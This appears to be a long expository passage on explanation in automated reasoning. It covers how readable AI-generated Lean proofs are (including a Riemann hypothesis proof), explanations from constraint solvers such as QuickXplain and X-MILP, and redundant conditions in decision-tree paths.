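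Lean keeps definitions and theorems under their own names, so a proof can be at the assertion level from the start. The whole proof of the subset example can be `h hx`, where `h` is the fact that F is a subset of G and `hx` the fact that x is in F. Lean looks up the definition of "subset" by itself. Single steps are therefore often no smaller than a mathematician's, but there are far too many of them:

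| Theorem | Text by people | Lean proof by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages | 43.1 million lines |
| Riemann hypothesis | None at release | About 17 million lines |

The first row comes from TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The comparison is slightly skewed against Lean, because Andrew Wiles's 129 pages rely on much earlier work that the Lean version also had to prove. The second row comes from Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about a proof that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Dozens of AI agents formalized the proof in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy problems and many small errors in the published arguments, so the checking was worthwhile even if nobody reads the formal version.

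A reader must also understand the statement that the code proves, which can be hard. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. His version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once. But the statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of its 26 exceptional groups.

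Lean code published with a paper does not always cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

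### What mathematicians report about reading them

For Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, people had the explanation first and the Lean proof added certainty. For the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, the Lean proof came first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the Lean code without a paper on November 20, 2026. The groups that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day.

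Alpöge wrote that a paper would run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages, but later called that number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's reaction: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

In interviews summarized by HeadTopics, which took place before the announcement, mathematicians discussed how they would feel about such a proof. Jordan Ellenberg said that 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read would not be a proof for him. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought it would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could take it apart and study the pieces. Daniel Litt thought AI could help people work through a badly explained proof, but that a proof too complex for a person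 to read in a lifetime would do little beyond making people more confident in something most already believed.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and say that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of understanding. The Lean code is not a proof by that definition. The dispute is mostly over the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true either way and everyone involved wants to know why.

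Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. They also posted an edition meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines. The shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow, much as with Horacek's exceptions.

### From Lean back into prose

Something like the sketches that Horacek found missing now exists, in a form close to his suggestion about proof plans. Before the agents started on the classification theorem, their developers gave them a blueprint of its main results and how these depend on one another. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues turned the blueprint into an interactive map with about 100 milestones, on which readers can compare the plan with the finished code. The approach worked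 because people had already organized the argument over several decades.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the outline had to come from the code. The hypothesis states that certain points, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) offers the argument at several levels of detail: three short statements, a map of 14 components, and links to the Lean source. Simplified further, the three statements are:

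1. Certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums over the limit, so there is none.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically, so there is none to the left either.

A reader with no training in the field can see from this sketch how the parts fit together. Its second and third statements describe well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, for which the sketch only names the tools used in the proof.

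A much longer text has the same gap. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of three AI systems within two days of the release. The guide derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, again an upper limit on a sum over primes and their powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Rubinstein says so and calls the guide a work in progress. Two longer accounts followed, one of 1,155 pages and one of 1,687. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either account in full.

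That review matters because Lean has checked only the code, not the prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, a theorem about fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Similarly, REX, the expert system with a separate line of explanation, gave explanations that differed from the reasoning behind its conclusions. Such a difference does less harm in mathematics, because a different argument still explains why a theorem is true if the argument is valid. But the reader has to check that argument without help from Lean.

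It is harder to judge whether such texts convey the main idea of a proof than whether they are correct. The most encouraging case is a shorter proof, in which one of OpenAI's October papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that, a few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarized its argument in half a page. An expert can therefore extract the main idea from at least some AI proofs. But this is a single case, and the paper was of ordinary length, not a translation of millions of lines of code.

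Mathematicians would normally see applying the method to a new problem as a sign of understanding, but that test has become less reliable. On November 29 Axiom announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions, relying on three results that it assumed without proof. If AI agents did most of this work, as they did for the classification, the extension is little evidence of what people have understood.

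In the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge did explain one idea in words: Claude's suggestion to link together about √X "theta lifts", a standard construction in number theory, when studying the primes up to X. He expected it to astonish mathematicians, but readers need the right vocabulary to follow even the idea of a proof, and those who don't know theta lifts won't understand this one. Alpöge could pick it out because he had watched the proof develop and knew what had been surprising. Tao calls this kind of knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, which includes the failed attempts and what was learned from them. The Lean code does not contain this knowledge, so a translation of the code cannot supply it, although the records of Alpöge's sessions with Claude might.

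## Constraint systems: conflicts, contrasts and step-by-step derivations

Constraint systems have an advantage over theorem provers because people usually state the constraints in their own terms. A constraint problem has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. In the school timetable, each lesson is a variable, its domain is the list of free slots, and the rule against double-booking teachers is a constraint. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies all the constraints.

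A solver for such problems mostly does two things. It removes values that the constraints rule out, which is called propagation. When that is not enough, it tries a value and backs up if the attempt fails.

### What the solver leaves out

Suppose a teacher asks why chemistry is on Monday morning. Telling her that all constraints hold would be true, but it wouldn't explain the choice of Monday, because the same is true of every other lesson and every other valid timetable. Horacek suggested listing the constraints that the solution only just meets, such as the seat limit when a class of 30 uses a laboratory with 30 seats. If the solver stopped at the first satisfactory timetable, it could also report how much of the search it had completed, though he thought the unexplored part would be hard to describe.

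The teacher is more likely to ask why chemistry is not on Tuesday at nine. If the laboratory is closed on Tuesday mornings, the solver drops that slot without checking whether the teacher is free. Citing the closure reports the solver's reasoning faithfully but may leave out other obstacles. The teacher might persuade the school to open the laboratory, then find that she has another class at nine.

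After a dead end, many solvers store the combination of choices that caused it so that they can avoid it later. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) point out in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* that these stored reasons are meant to make propagation effective, not to be read by people. An older approach, the truth maintenance system, records a justification for every inference, but it works only if the solver supplies one each time. Most later methods therefore use the solver only to check whether a set of constraints has a solution, and build the explanation from many such checks. These checks are the extra searching that Horacek recommended.

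### When there is no solution

Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, in *Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction*, a survey of the field, use an example that goes back to the computer scientist Ulrich Junker. A customer is choosing options for a car and has five wishes:

- The options cost no more than 3,000 in total.
- The car has a roof rack (500).
- It is a convertible (500).
- It has a CD player (500).
- It has leather seats (2,600).

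The manufacturer adds a rule that a convertible cannot have a roof rack. This is a background constraint, which the customer cannot change.

No car satisfies all five wishes. A conflict is a set of wishes that cannot all hold given the background constraints, and it is a minimal conflict if the rest become possible once any one of them is dropped. There are four minimal conflicts here:

- roof rack and convertible, because of the manufacturer's rule
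- budget, roof rack and leather seats, which cost 3,100
- budget, convertible and leather seats, which also cost 3,100
- budget, CD player and leather seats, at the same price

A minimal conflict is focused, since every item in it is needed for the contradiction. But it can mislead someone who wants to fix the problem. Suppose the program shows only the conflict between the budget, the roof rack and the leather seats. If the customer gives up the roof rack, the convertible and the leather seats are still over budget, and if she gives up the leather seats, the roof rack still conflicts with the convertible.

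To get a car, she has to give up at least one wish from each of the four conflicts. A set that contains something from every conflict is called a hitting set. The wishes that remain form a relaxation, meaning a set that can be satisfied, and the relaxation is maximal if she cannot add back any other wish. She has five such choices:

| Give up | Keep | Cost of options |
|---|---|---|
| Roof rack, leather seats | Budget, convertible, CD player | 1,000 |
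| Convertible, leather seats | Budget, roof rack, CD player | 1,000 |
| Roof rack, convertible, CD player | Budget, leather seats | 2,600 |
| Budget, roof rack | Convertible, CD player, leather seats | 3,600 |
| Budget, convertible | Roof rack, CD player, leather seats | 3,600 |

Most customers would probably find this table more useful than the list of conflicts. It also shows that if she gives up the budget, she needs to spend only another 600. The conflicts are still needed to explain why she cannot have everything.

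Gupta and colleagues note that the numbers of minimal conflicts and maximal relaxations can both grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so a program for a large problem can show only a selection. In 2007 O'Sullivan and colleagues proposed a representative selection, in which each wish that the customer could either keep or give up is kept in at least one row and given up in at least one other. For the car, three of the five rows are enough: giving up the roof rack and leather seats, giving up the budget and convertible, and giving up everything except the budget and leather seats.

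Clancey found that MYCIN's rules left out the reasons behind them, and a conflict has the same gap. The conflict includes the rule against roof racks on convertibles but not the reason for the rule. The program can give that reason only if somebody recorded it.

### QuickXplain

A program could find a minimal conflict by removing the constraints one at a time and putting each one back only if the rest can be satisfied without it. This takes a separate check for every constraint, and each check may itself be a hard problem.

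Junker's QuickXplain, published in its final form in 2004, speeds up the search by splitting the list in half and keeping one half in force while it searches the other. Researchers had long believed that splitting the list could not work, because a conflict may have members in both halves. The method relies on the fact that adding constraints to a set that already fails can never make it succeed.

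Suppose the customer lists her wishes in the order budget, roof rack, convertible, CD player, leather seats. After confirming that the whole list fails, QuickXplain can proceed as follows:

1. It puts the budget and the roof rack in the background and checks whether they fail by themselves. They don't, so the conflict must include something from the rest of the list.
2. It adds the convertible to the background. The three wishes now fail, so the CD player and leather seats are unnecessary. The convertible must belong to the conflict, because the other two were possible without it.
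3. It returns to the budget and the roof rack, this time with only the convertible in the background. A convertible is possible by itself, so at least one of these two wishes must also belong to the conflict.
4. It adds the budget to the background. A convertible within the budget is possible, so the roof rack belongs to the conflict.
5. It checks the convertible and the roof rack without the budget. They fail, so the budget does not belong to the conflict.

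The answer is the roof rack and the convertible. Five wishes are too few to show any saving, but in a long list a single check can eliminate hundreds of constraints.

The order of the list affects the result. If the customer puts the budget first, then the leather seats, the CD player, the roof rack and the convertible, the same procedure finds the conflict between the first three. QuickXplain avoids later items when earlier ones already conflict. This is a sensible way to choose between several conflicts, because a customer who lists her wishes by importance will see a conflict among the things she cares about most.

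QuickXplain is hard to explain. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, reports that students and even professors who specialize in algorithms usually had to work through an example in writing before they understood it. He also published what he describes as its first correctness proof, 16 years after Junker's paper. Users can still trust its answer without understanding the method, because anyone can check that a roof rack and a convertible break the manufacturer's rule.

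The conflict that QuickXplain finds may not be the one that stopped the solver. This matters less than it would for a neural network, because the constraints define what counts as a correct answer. Any correct solver must reject a convertible with a roof rack, whatever steps it takes. But an engineer who suspects a bug in the solver still needs the record of the steps it took.

### "Why not my version?"

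Most optimization software returns a solution that is supposed to be the best, but the user may have expected a different one and want to know why it wasn't chosen. In *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025) turn this question into a constraint problem with no solution, so that a minimal conflict among the constraints can answer it.

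Mixed-integer linear programming minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits, when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Companies use it for schedules, routes and auctions. In the paper's example, a project has 30 activities that share four resources, and the shortest possible schedule takes 43 time units. The user asks why activity 24 does not finish before time 41.

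The system, X-MILP, writes *x*(24,*t*) for a variable that is 1 if activity 24 finishes at time *t* and 0 otherwise. It then combines three things:

- the original constraints of the project
- the user's alternative, *x*(24,1) + *x*(24,2) + … + *x*(24,40) = 1, which means that activity 24 finishes at some time from 1 to 40
- a demand that the result be at least as good, so the project takes no more than 43 time units

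If some schedule meets all of these, the user's version is just as good, and the software picked one of several equally short schedules. Otherwise, X-MILP extracts a minimal conflict, called an irreducible infeasible subsystem. If the conflict does not include the limit of 43, the alternative is impossible however long the project takes, which is worth telling the user.

A list of inequalities would not help most planners, so X-MILP puts each constraint into words using templates such as "Activity *h* must be completed before activity *j* starts" or "Resource *r* is scarce at time *t*". It also draws the constraints as a graph, linking any two that share a variable. This graph is always connected. Because the conflict is minimal, if the graph had separate pieces, each piece could be satisfied by itself. The pieces would share no variables, so they could all be satisfied together, and there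 would be no conflict.

The user can ask eight types of question about a schedule, including why one activity finished at a given time instead of another. Each type either forces something that did not happen or forbids something that did. The questions take the contrastive form that Miller recommends, and the user states the foil, so the program does not have to guess it. An expert has to write the templates and translate the question types for each new kind of problem, although language models can now do some of this work.

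Earlier systems computed the best schedule that followed the user's wish and compared it with the original. They might report that the project would take 46 time units instead of 43. Lera-Leri and colleagues cite Miller's finding that people prefer causes to numbers, and give only reasons. A manager deciding whether to insist on the change may well want both reasons and numbers, because the constraints do not show how much the change would delay the project.

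Tests of X-MILP included 1,440 scheduling problems with up to 90 activities. The median time to compute a conflict was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to find the best schedule. Auctions in which people bid on combinations of goods were harder. For one type with 100 or 200 bids, computing a conflict took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as choosing the winners. The tests measured only computing time and the size of the conflicts, not whether planners understand the graphs.

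In 1992 Horacek tried a more ambitious method, which looked for sets of constraints that dominate others so that an explanation could cite the ones that decided the result. He acknowledged in 2017 that it required exploring the entire search space, which is infeasible for most practical problems. X-MILP avoids this because modern solvers can prove that whole regions contain no solution without visiting every point in them. But it reports whichever minimal conflict the solver finds, which may not be the most informative one.

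Searching for the smallest conflict instead usually made little difference to the conflict's size. The smallest conflict was the same size as the one the standard solver had found in about 70 percent of cases, and it was smaller by more than two constraints in only 7 percent. The search took 40,000 times as long on average. The standard solver's conflict seems the better choice for everyday use, especially since the smallest conflict may not be the easiest to understand.

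### Showing how an answer follows

A conflict shows which constraints are responsible for a result, but the user may not see how they lead to it. If a conflict contains 20 constraints, working out why they clash can be hard. A step-wise explanation reaches the result in small steps, each of which uses a few constraints and facts to derive a new fact. In a hospital roster, one step might explain that a nurse has the night shift because the other nurses asked for earlier shifts and the night shift needs a minimum number of staff.

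Bogaerts, Gamba and colleagues, in *Step-Wise Explanations of Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, developed the method on logic grid puzzles. In one puzzle, four people in a restaurant order different pastas with different sauces at different prices, and the reader must work out who had what from the clues. Besides its clues, every puzzle has two kinds of general rule. One matches each person with exactly one sauce, each sauce with one pasta, and so on. The other links these matches, so if Angie chose arrabbiata and the arrabbiata came with farfalle, then Angie ate farfalle.

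Programs can also use minimal conflicts to find a step. To explain why Angie ate farfalle, the program adds the assumption that she did not to the facts and rules it already has. The result is contradictory, so it contains a minimal conflict, which here consists of the assumption, the two facts about arrabbiata and the linking rule. Removing the assumption from this conflict leaves the explanation, with nothing superfluous in it.

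There are usually many possible next steps, so the program needs a measure of how hard each one is. Its cost function adds up the following:

- 1 for each fact and each constraint that the step uses
- 20 for each clue
- 20 if the step combines several general rules without a clue

The step about Angie has a score of 3, for two facts and one rule. A step that uses a clue, one general rule and one fact has a score of 23, because using the clue adds 20. That number is meant to be larger than any reasonable count of facts and constraints, so that the program uses up everything that follows from a single general rule before it turns to a clue, and tries single clues before pairs. At each point the program takes the lowest-scoring step it can find. It does not plan the whole sequence, because there are far too many possible sequences and it is unclear whether a good one has a low average score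 or no very hard step.

The explanations of eight puzzles from a book had between 111 and 123 steps. Fewer than a fifth of the steps used a clue, and none needed two clues together. The pasta puzzle took 82 steps and was the only one that required combining several general rules. It is also hard for people, since only four of the 80 researchers who tried it at a conference solved it.

The hardest step, with a difficulty score of 28, showed that the farfalle did not cost $8. It combined a clue with three earlier facts and several general rules, and few readers would follow it at a glance. Bogaerts and colleagues therefore added a way to break such steps down. The program assumes that the farfalle did cost $8 and explains in small steps how this leads to a contradiction, because the rotini would then have to cost $16, which does not fit the clue. Horacek similarly wanted some assertion-level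 steps in proofs broken down further. Grouping easy steps together would also help, since more than 100 steps is a lot to read.

A minimal conflict is not necessarily the cheapest one, so the original program could miss a simpler step. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, found a way to guarantee the cheapest. It uses the relation between conflicts and hitting sets in reverse: just as every repair must contain something from each conflict, every conflict must contain something from each repair. The car shows how such a search can work if each wish costs 1:

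1. The program finds one repair, which is to give up the roof rack, convertible and CD player. Any conflict must include one of these, so it tests the roof rack alone.
2. A car with a roof rack is possible. The program adds wishes until no more fit, and this gives a second repair: give up the convertible and leather seats.
3. The convertible is in both repairs, so the program tests it alone. It is possible too, and leads to a third repair: give up the roof rack and leather seats.
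4. No single wish is in all three repairs, so any conflict must have at least two members. The program tests the roof rack with the convertible. They fail, so no conflict is cheaper.

With this and other improvements, explanations scored better on the cost function and took up to 56 percent less time on average than with a standard method.

### Whose idea of simple?

The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the cost function reflects how hard an explanation is to understand. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, by Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), gives a Sudoku example in which the smaller of two explanations is harder to understand. Both show that a certain cell must contain a 6. The smaller one uses seven items (four facts and three constraints), and the reader has to combine all three constraints. The larger one uses nine items (eight facts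 and one constraint), but it is easier to follow because the other eight cells that the constraint covers already contain every other digit, so only the 6 is left.

A designer could give constraints more weight than facts, but the right weights depend on the puzzle and the person, and people find it hard to state them as numbers. Foschini and colleagues therefore learn the weights from users' choices. Their program, MACHOP, shows two explanations, and the user picks the better one or expresses no preference.

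After each choice, the program raises the weight of whatever the rejected explanation had more of and lowers the weight of whatever the chosen one had more of. Suppose someone prefers an explanation with eight facts and one constraint to one with four facts and three constraints. The weight of facts then falls and the weight of constraints rises. Facts are more numerous and would otherwise dominate the adjustment, so the program first divides each count by the larger of the two explanations' counts for that category. The changes are then proportional to −0.5 for facts and +0.67 for constraints. The program itself uses finer categories, such as whether a constraint concerns a row, a column or a block.

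The choice of pairs shown to the user also matters. An earlier method often offered a second explanation that was no better than the first in any respect, so the answer was obvious and the program learned nothing from it. MACHOP requires the second to be better in at least one respect. It also favors pairs that differ in features that seem important to the user or that it has rarely tested.

In a test with 30 people, each participant trained both methods and then went through a new Sudoku in 56 steps. At each step they compared an explanation based on their learned preferences with the smallest one:

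| Choices made in training | Preferred MACHOP's explanation to the smallest | Preferred the earlier method's to the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 16.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 38.8% |

After ten choices, people preferred the smallest explanation more often. After 30, they clearly preferred MACHOP's explanations, and another 20 choices added little. This is good evidence that the smallest explanation is often not the one people like best, but weaker evidence that they understood the preferred explanations better, because the test did not measure understanding and covered only Sudoku.

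Thirty comparisons are worth making for a planner who will use the same scheduling software every day. A customer who wants a single refusal explained will not make them, so in her case the designer has to rely on weights that suit people in general.

### Starting from the solver's proof

Step-wise explanations are slow to compute because each step requires its own search. The first version took between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle. Many solvers can now write a proof of their answer as they run, like the certificate for the Pythagorean triples. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert such proofs into explanations of why a problem has no solution.

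The proofs are unsuitable for people as they stand. A single step can derive a long list of alternatives about several variables, while a step in an explanation should establish something simple about one variable, such as "this cell is a 4". Modeling software also translates the user's constraints into simpler ones before passing them to the solver, and often adds auxiliary variables that were not in the original problem.

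For example, suppose two jobs need the same machine. One starts at time *x* and takes 4 hours, and the other starts at time *y* and takes 6. The user writes that either *x* + 4 ≤ *y* or *y* + 6 ≤ *x*. The software may introduce a new variable *a* with the constraint "if *a* is 1, then *x* + 4 ≤ *y*". A proof step can then draw a conclusion about *a*, which means nothing to the user.

The conversion has several stages:

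1. Remove every step that draws a conclusion about an auxiliary variable, and pass its reasons on to the later steps that used it.
2. Replace the solver's constraints with the user's constraints that they came from.
3. Delete steps that nothing later depends on.
4. Remove steps whose conclusions concern more than one variable, again passing on their reasons.
5. Merge steps that have the same reasons.

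The program can also shorten the list of reasons for each step by finding a minimal conflict. It can search only the reasons the solver used, which keeps the explanation closer to the solver's derivation, or all the user's constraints and everything already derived, which usually gives simpler steps.

Bleukx and colleagues compared these methods with an earlier one that searches for each step separately. They used Sudokus with no solution, factory schedules with an impossible deadline, and a collection of models into which they had put errors. The table gives the average number of steps, followed by the average number of constraints in the hardest step:

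| Method | Sudoku | Factory schedules | Models with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each step | 37.2 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 7.3 / 1.4 |
| Proof, basic conversion | 85.9 / 7.5 | 24.3 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 3.5 |
| Proof, reasons chosen from all constraints | 62.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.0 |

On the Sudokus and schedules, the basic conversion was about 100 times faster than the separate searches, and even the slowest variant was at least ten times faster. The separate searches also ran out of memory or exceeded the one-hour limit on 29 of the 102 models. For the schedules, the basic conversion gave much longer explanations than the separate searches, but choosing the reasons from all constraints made them nearly as short. For Sudoku, both conversions gave clearly longer explanations with harder steps, because the solver's proof did not always use the facts that are easiest to explain.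 These figures again measure size, which is an imperfect guide to what people find easy, as the Sudoku cell with the 6 shows.

Each time the program removes a step about an auxiliary variable, later steps take over its reasons and become larger. In the extreme case, only the last step remains, and the user is back to a bare list of constraints that cannot all hold. Keeping some of these variables could make explanations shorter, if the program could explain what they stand for. In the machine example this would be easy, since *a* = 1 guarantees that the 4-hour job goes first. But modeling software introduces auxiliary variables in many ways, and Bleukx and colleagues consider it an open question how to include them in explanations for users.

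## Decision trees: paths, redundant conditions and human vocabulary

A decision tree needs no extra search to explain a decision. The path it records is often short enough to read aloud, so researchers have long treated the path as the explanation. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped develop the standard methods for learning trees, gave trees an A+ for interpretability.

### Two questions about a tree

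A textbook by Poole and Mackworth contains a small tree that predicts whether a user will read a post in an online discussion. It tests the length first, then the thread, then the author, and stops as soon as it reaches a prediction:

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | (not tested) | (not tested) | Skip |
| Short | New | (not tested) | Read |
| Short | Follow-up | Known | Read |
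| Short | Follow-up | Unknown | Skip |

Suppose the tree predicts "read" for a short follow-up post by a known author. If someone asks why, Horacek's answer is the whole path: the post is short, it is a follow-up, and its author is known. If someone asks why the prediction is not "skip", the answer is a test at which the case left a path to "skip". Both length and author are such tests here, and Horacek would have the program choose the more suitable one. Author seems the better choice, because the path taken and the path to "skip" are the same up to that test.

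This method can mislead someone who wants a different result. A long follow-up by an unknown author fails the first test on both "read" paths, so the answer to "why not read?" would be that the post is long. But a shorter version would still get "skip", because short follow-ups by unknown authors also get "skip".

A better method compares the case with every condition on each path to the other category. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use the same tree as an example. The comparison shows that the long post would change category if it were short and started a new thread, or if it were short and had a known author. Each path gives at most one such set of changes, so a program can list them all quickly.

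### Conditions that make no difference

The path for the short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, but the follow-up condition is unnecessary, because the prediction would still be "read" if the post had started a new thread. "Short, by a known author" is a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the result whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee.

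*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the simplest example of a redundant condition, a tree for "x1 or x2". The tree has to test one variable first, say x1. When x1 is false and x2 is true, the path includes both conditions, although "x2 is true" is enough for the result. The extra condition is there because every case must follow exactly one path. The natural rules, "x1 is true" and "x2 is true", overlap when both variables are true, and the tree prevents the overlap by adding "x1 is false" to the second rule.

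The number of unnecessary conditions can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of n sensors detects smoke, which makes it a case of "x1 or x2 or ... or xn". The tree is a chain:

1. Test x1. If it is true, sound the alarm. If not, go on.
2. Test x2 in the same way, and so on down the line.
3. At the end, test xn. If it is true, sound the alarm. If not, stay silent.

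When only xn is true, the path lists n conditions, and all but one concern sensors that detected nothing. The sufficient reason is just that xn is true, so with 20 sensors the path is 20 times as long as it needs to be.

A better learning program cannot avoid this. Whichever sensor the tree tests first, a positive reading determines the result, and a negative one leaves the same problem with one sensor fewer. Every accurate tree without pointless tests is therefore a chain, and its longest paths have n conditions. Izza and colleagues also proved that a tree is free of redundant conditions only if its categories can be described by rules that never overlap and cannot be shortened. They argue that few trees learned in practice will meet this requirement.

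Their measurements on 67 public data sets support this. They trained trees with two programs, one from the company Interpretable AI and an older one called ITI. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9 percent in the ITI trees had at least one redundant condition. Even programs that search for the smallest accurate tree produce such paths. In one tree from such a program, for tic-tac-toe, six of the eight paths had redundant conditions, and one path with five conditions needed only two.

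These percentages count paths, but some paths apply to many more cases than others. The redundant paths covered 20.1 percent of all possible inputs for the first program and 37.7 percent for the second. These figures treat every combination of inputs as equally common, so they are only a rough guide to how often users would get a redundant explanation.

Long paths have the most conditions that can be removed. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva manually inspected a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease and found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were unnecessary.

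### Removing the unnecessary conditions

A program can find a sufficient reason by testing the conditions on the path one at a time. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, demonstrate this on a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, the most severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One patient's path has five conditions, which concern age, petechiae (small spots on the skin), a stiff neck, vomiting, and a "zone" numbered 0, 1 or 2. The patient is over 5, has neither petechiae nor a stiff neck, and is in zone 0. The tree predicts the disease. The program then proceeds as follows:

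1. It lets the age vary and keeps the other conditions fixed. A patient aged 5 or under without petechiae would get the opposite prediction, so the age condition stays.
2. It lets the answer about petechiae vary. No path to the opposite prediction becomes possible, so it drops this condition and leaves the answer free from then on.
3. It drops the conditions on the stiff neck and vomiting for the same reason.
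4. It lets the zone vary. A patient in zone 1 would get the opposite prediction, so this condition stays.

The remaining conditions are "over 5 and in zone 0", so the tree predicts the most severe form of meningitis for such patients without requiring any symptoms. Izza and colleagues take this as a sign that something is wrong with the tree. The patients were presumably already suspected of having meningitis, so the rule may be less absurd than it looks, but a doctor would certainly want to know about it. The full path hides the problem because it looks like the record of a careful examination.

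Unnecessary conditions can also seem to count against the prediction. Another published tree predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes, it predicts "yes". The conditions on the path include "no juvenile crimes" and "no more than three prior offenses", neither of which seems a reason to expect another crime. The procedure removes the first and leaves "two or three prior offenses, and aged 25 or under". The upper limit of three is still misleading, because the tree also predicts "yes" for anyone with four or more. Izza and colleagues left removing such limits to later work.

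For the trees from Interpretable AI's program, the procedure took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds for training. The order in which the procedure tests the conditions can affect which sufficient reason it finds, and it may not find the smallest one, which is much harder to compute.

### In defense of the path

The path is still a faithful record of what the program did, including its check of whether the post was a follow-up. An engineer who suspects that a smoke sensor is broken needs the list of sensors that reported nothing. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) still use the rule formed by the path to explain a prediction, and consider trees transparent unless they are large.

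Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the case against paths assumes that brevity matters. They argue that it must, since otherwise the complete input would also count as an explanation. This is a good reply to someone who wants to know what determined the result, but it is less convincing for the engineer, because a path, unlike the complete input, leaves out the inputs that the program never checked.

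A sufficient reason can cite inputs the program never checked. For the long follow-up by an unknown author, "a follow-up by an unknown author" is a sufficient reason for "skip", because the prediction would be the same at any length. But the program stopped after testing the length and never checked the thread or the author. The procedure above chooses only from conditions on the path, so its answer includes only what the program checked. For most people its answer is therefore better, and the full path can be available to anyone tracing a fault.

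Huang and Marques-Silva also show how to avoid running the procedure for each case, by replacing the tree with a set of rules that contain no redundant conditions. For the alarm, there would be one rule for each sensor that detects smoke and one for when none does. Every case matches at least one rule. Unlike the paths of a tree, several rules may apply to the same case, but they always agree on the category.

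### Tests that people recognize

Shortening a path does not help if the remaining conditions mean nothing to the reader. This was Horacek's main concern about trees, because a learning program chooses its tests to sort examples efficiently rather than to match human concepts.

In 2017 Horacek knew of only one attempt to solve this problem, an experiment that Michalski and Negri published in 1977 on the chess ending of king and pawn against king. The side with the pawn usually wins if the pawn reaches the far end and becomes a queen, and otherwise the game is a draw. By Horacek's account, a tree learned from the positions of the pieces alone was compact, but players found it hard to understand. When the learning program favored players' concepts, the tree was less compact but much easier to understand.

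One of these concepts is the pawn's square. A pawn on a4 needs four moves to reach a8, so players imagine a square with its corners at a4, a8, e8 and e4. If the defending king can step into this square on its move, it can usually catch the pawn. Another is the opposition, in which the kings face each other with one square between them and whoever has to move must give way. A tree that uses only the rows and columns of the pieces needs several comparisons to express either idea, and the reader has to work out what they have in common.

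Horacek gives no figures for the size of the trees or for how well players understood them, so the experiment shows that a designer can guide a tree toward using human concepts, but not how much this helps. It also depended on people who already knew which concepts mattered.

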